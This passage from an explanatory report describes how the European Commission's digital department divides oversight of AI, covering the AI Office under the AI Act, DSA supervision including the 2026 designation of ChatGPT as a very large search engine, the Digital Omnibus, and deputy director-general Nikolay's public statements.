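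By November 2025 the office had six units. The chips unit had moved to Directorate C, and a new unit covered AI safety. The managers who had run the units for "smart communities" in Directorate C and digital health in Directorate H now ran AI for Societal Good and AI in Health and Life Sciences, respectively. The department appears to have moved their old teams into the office and given them an AI brief. All of these pieces came from Skordas's side of the department in 2024, not Nikolay's.

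The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a page updated after May 2026, puts the staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists, technology specialists and administrative assistants. The number who police AI companies is probably smaller, because the office also has the job of promoting AI in Europe. Judging by their names, four of its six units work mainly on research, innovation and the use of AI in particular fields, while the other two, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, deal with rules and risks. In November 2025 the safety unit had no permanent head, so Sioli was running it.

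### What the AI Office does under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities supervise most of these. The AI Office is responsible for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products.

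Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material used to train it. The Act treats the most powerful models as a "systemic risk", meaning that their failures or misuse could do harm across the EU, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

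To supervise a company, the office can ask it for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the office can demand access to the model and evaluate it. The Commission can then require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the companies' duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine them a year later.

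The office's other regulatory work is less adversarial. The office draws up codes of practice with AI developers and independent experts, which show companies how to meet their duties, and writes guidelines on the law. It also helps national authorities apply the Act in the same way, partly through the AI Board, where every member state has a seat.

### Who oversees the AI Office

Nikolay oversees neither the AI Office nor the Commission's general policy on AI. Both belong to Directorate A, which is run by Sioli, who reports to Skordas, who in turn reports to Viola. The directory listed Directorate A under Skordas in April 2024, just before the reorganisation, and still did in November 2025. Nikolay's July 2026 entry does not include Directorate A. Her MWC Barcelona biography lists platforms, connectivity, data, media, and international and interinstitutional relations, but not AI.

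This evidence does not cover Nikolay's first sixteen months in the department, because the directory dates from April 2024. By then, Parliament and the national governments had already agreed on the AI Act. The deputies may have divided the work differently during the negotiations, although nothing suggests that they did.

She may also have stood in for Skordas at times, since deputies cover for one another during absences. A longer arrangement would probably have appeared in the directory, which marks acting appointments, including several in DG CNECT. It does not show Nikolay acting for Skordas, or Skordas's post as vacant, on either date.

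Her directorates still have a say in some questions about AI, most clearly copyright. The AI Office checks whether AI companies have a policy for respecting copyright, but the unit responsible for copyright law is in Directorate I, under Nikolay. A dispute about what companies may use to train their models would therefore concern both deputies. Nikolay also oversees the department's general unit for relations with other countries, while the AI Office has its own adviser on international affairs. She is also responsible for data policy and the DSA, which affect AI companies too.

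## Platform and data rules as they reached AI services, 2023–2026

Nikolay's portfolio covers AI mainly through the DSA, because in August 2026 ChatGPT became one of the services her directorates supervise. Data law also connects her portfolio to AI, because companies train AI models on huge collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people.

### How the DSA works

Any company that hosts other people's content in the EU must let users report illegal material and must respond to the reports. National authorities can also order it to remove particular items. What counts as illegal depends on other EU laws and on the law of each country, because the DSA does not define it.

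The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. Designated services have further duties, which start four months after the company receives notice. Companies publish their user numbers every six months.

At least once a year, the company must then assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, health, fundamental rights or elections. It must reduce the risks it finds, for instance by changing how it recommends videos, and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study the same risks.

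The company chooses the remedies, and the Commission judges whether they are good enough. The law can therefore cover features invented after Parliament voted on it. However, cases are hard to build because the Commission has to show that a company's precautions were inadequate, not just that it hosted a forbidden post. If the Commission succeeds, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Digital Watch's *EU investigates Meta and TikTok for DSA breaches*.

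### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI had reported an average of 159 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold for designation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. On the same day the Commission designated as platforms the discussion site Reddit, with 57.2 million monthly EU users, and the gaming service Roblox, with about 48 million.

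Members of the European Parliament had been pressing the Commission to act, citing safety concerns, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*. Classifying ChatGPT was harder than establishing its user figure, because the DSA has only two categories of very large service, online platforms and search engines. An online platform stores what its users supply and spreads it to the public, as Reddit does, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer for the person who asked. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that takes a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites and returns results in any format.

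In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, reasoning that it is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

This argument is strongest when ChatGPT searches the web and links to its sources, and weaker when it writes a poem or comforts an unhappy teenager without consulting any website. Yet conversations without a search probably matter more for the risks to minors and mental health that the Commission wants OpenAI to assess. The announcement gives the Commission powers to examine the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". The Commission therefore seems to want to look beyond web search, but OpenAI could dispute how far the designation reaches.

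The four months allowed for compliance ran from 31 August to the end of December 2026. The Commission's text, as later reposted, gives the deadline as "by January 2027", as does Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. In early December, therefore, OpenAI was still within its preparation period, and the Commission could not yet penalise it for a missing or poor risk assessment. Reports from the day of the decision, including Stanciuc's article and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), put the deadline at the end of November, probably because of a slip in the first version of the announcement.

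### Two supervisors for OpenAI

The DSA covers ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act covers the models that OpenAI builds it on. Under the DSA, the Commission works with Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where ChatGPT has its EU establishment. The AI Office supervises the models.

If ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice, the DSA teams, on Nikolay's side of DG CNECT, could ask whether OpenAI had foreseen this and what it had changed in the product, such as age checks or default settings. If the worry were that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Office, on Thomas Skordas's side, would examine how OpenAI had tested and protected the model, which would matter even if ChatGPT did not exist.

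Many faults will concern both the DSA and the AI Act. To prevent double work, the AI Act's preamble provides that if a company manages the risks of a built-in model under the DSA, regulators should presume that it has met the matching duties in the AI Act, unless a significant risk falls outside the DSA. Somebody still has to decide which risks fall outside the DSA, and that decision would involve the responsibilities of both deputies.

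Nikolay's directorates also deal with generative AI in services that the Commission designated earlier. Prabhat Agarwal, the director for online platforms, named it as a key issue for DSA enforcement in 2026, according to *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says* (Brandstätter, 2026). Far fewer cases have been completed. The first DSA fine, €120 million for Elon Musk's platform X in December 2025, was for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and refusing to give researchers public data, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The decision did not settle whether X had dealt properly with the risks of its chatbot, Grok.

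### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend much of its own digital legislation in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that one part changes the AI Act and the other would change the GDPR, the rules on privacy in electronic communications, and several laws on sharing data.

The most contested idea in the data part is a narrower definition of personal data. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and send the file to an AI developer. The hospital would still have to follow the GDPR because it holds the key to the codes, but the developer might not have to if it could not reasonably work out who the patients were.

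Under a second change, developers could train AI on clearly personal data by relying on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent but obliges the company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Some developers already do this, and the proposal would give them more legal certainty.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the package a "massive reopening" of the EU's core digital protections, according to RTÉ. It objected that several new exceptions would let companies take data from people's devices without permission. Digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen presented the package as a way to remove "regulatory clutter", and justice commissioner Michael McGrath called the GDPR amendments "a balanced approach", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Both sides may be partly right. Clearer rules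 would spare companies legal work, but a company that falls outside the GDPR for a given dataset also escapes the duties to keep that data secure, limit its use and answer to the people it describes.

The AI part moved faster than the data part. Parliament adopted its position on the AI part on 16 June 2026, in wording that the Council was expected to accept (Council of the EU, 2026). The data part was still under discussion in late November, when McGrath told a privacy conference that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

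Nikolay's own part in the Omnibus is undocumented. Her data directorate is responsible for data-sharing policy, so her staff very likely worked on the Omnibus's data-sharing sections, but DG Justice is responsible for the GDPR. Yvo Volman, her director for data, told Parliament's civil liberties committee in September 2025 that an "overall moratorium" on the AI Act was "not on the table", Euronews reported. Two months later, in the Omnibus, the Commission proposed a narrower step, delaying the rules for high-risk AI. Volman's appearance shows that officials under Nikolay sometimes speak for the Commission on AI, but it is not evidence of her own opinion.

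### What Nikolay has said in public

Nikolay has spoken in public mostly about platforms, elections and Europe's digital infrastructure. The German economic news service iwd published an early interview with her as Deputy Director-General, *Wir müssen bei der Digitalisierung alle einen Gang hochschalten*. It is undated but probably from 2023, since she discussed plans that governments had to submit that October for meeting the EU's 2030 digital targets. She expected political and media pressure to make governments take the targets seriously. She also rejected the common German complaint that data protection holds up digitisation. People bank online without trouble, she argued, so they could deal with public offices online too, provided data protection was considered from the start.

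She gave her fullest recorded statement on the DSA on 29 January 2025, to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Germany was to vote on 23 February, and the new Trump administration had just taken office. The committee had also invited X, TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, but all three declined.

Nikolay told members that the DSA was neither a law about content nor an instrument of censorship, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025). She said it contained no duties to delete content, apart from orders by national authorities against illegal material, and dealt instead with the systemic risks of large platforms. Her account of the Commission's role is fair but a little too simple, because a company that knows about illegal content and leaves it online can become liable for it, which gives the company a reason to delete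 when in doubt.

By then the Commission had designated 25 services and opened ten formal proceedings. She cited as a success the case of TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people vouchers for spending more time on it. TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without assessing the risks, and she feared it would keep minors hooked. After the Commission threatened emergency measures, TikTok promised not to offer the scheme in Europe.

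Much of the hearing was about the election. Nikolay described a round table with platforms and civil society, and a stress test that week to rehearse what might go wrong. Klaus Müller, the head of Germany's network regulator, gave the example of a defamatory post about a leading candidate on the day before the vote, which authorities and platforms would have to deal with within hours. Nikolay said the annulled Romanian election had shown how disinformation could combine with cyberattacks on infrastructure, so regulators had to keep reassessing the risk.

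Her one remark about AI was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. She said the Commission had been very worried about them before the 2024 European elections, so its guidelines that spring had asked platforms to label AI-generated content, in anticipation of the AI Act.

Asked about American accusations of censorship, she said that Meta had confirmed it would keep its fact-checking commitments in Europe for the time being, and that even X, which had left the EU's code on disinformation, had attended the round table. She saw no sign that the platforms were withdrawing from everyday work with regulators. The empty seats in the committee room suggested otherwise, although a company may well ignore a parliamentary committee while cooperating with an authority that can fine it. She conceded that Google had withdrawn from its fact-checking commitments and that researchers'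 access to public data was still "bumpy".

A liberal member, Maximilian Mordhorst, then asked how the Commission was preparing for the tariffs that US Vice-President JD Vance had threatened over the DSA. Nikolay had barely begun to answer when the chair interrupted and the session ended, because party groups had called emergency meetings. Earlier she had said only that the EU had made these rules together and that the Commission's job was to keep applying them.

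Technological sovereignty, the idea that Europe should depend less on foreign technology, has been another regular subject. At the DLD conference in Munich in 2025, she joined a panel on "EuroStack", a proposal for European digital infrastructure, according to its speaker page. On 2 March 2026 she was listed for a session called "The Tech Sovereignty Trade-Off" at MWC Barcelona. The Bundestag's *37. Sitzung (teilweise öffentlich)* (2026) lists another conversation between her and the digital committee, scheduled for 4 November 2026. These listings show her subjects and audiences, but not what she argued.

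In these statements, Nikolay said little about AI risk. Her concern about deepfakes related to elections and labelling, and the recorded remarks include no view on whether advanced models could become dangerous or how strictly the EU should control their developers.

### Too slow, too political?

Critics of DSA enforcement complain most often that it is slow. In late 2025 Digital Watch counted 14 proceedings, none of them concluded. That count understates the Commission's effect, since the TikTok Lite case changed a product without ending in a fine. But the fine on X took two years, according to MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year*, even though transparency breaches were among the easier ones to prove.

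Enforcement activity increased. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 DSA enforcement actions between May and the autumn of 2025, most of them to protect minors. The total includes requests for information, which take the Commission far less effort than a decision that has to hold up in court.

The suspicion of political influence is harder to test, because from outside, a case that politicians have held back looks the same as one that investigators are finding difficult. The commissioners who decide on fines against American companies also decide on trade policy towards the United States, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over the EU's digital laws. Virkkunen told Euronews in April 2025 that enforcement would go ahead despite American pressure. Table.Media's *DSA* (2026) described "a certain zeal" in the Commission's enforcement in February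 2026, but its assessment was that a risk of political influence remained. The EU was still holding to its laws in September 2026, according to n-tv's *Brüssel will "obszöne Macht" der US-Tech-Milliardäre zerschlagen* (2026).

Understaffing may be part of the explanation. The gaps among the DSA managers in November 2025 fit the complaint that the teams are too small, but the directory of managers does not show how many investigators work under them.

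Some experts want to move enforcement out of the Commission. A paper reported in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) called for a European digital agency to make the existing rules work in practice. An agency could hire specialists and, unlike the Commission, would have no tariffs to negotiate. But EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can give an agency, and judging whether a platform has done enough about a risk requires a lot of discretion. Governments and Parliament would also have to agree on a new law while the present cases continued.

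The Commission has mostly replied by defending its record. In one document it called effective implementation of the digital rules a priority and cited its action on minors and elections as evidence of "substantial progress". This is a better answer to the charge of inactivity than to the argument for independence, which would apply even if every case moved quickly.
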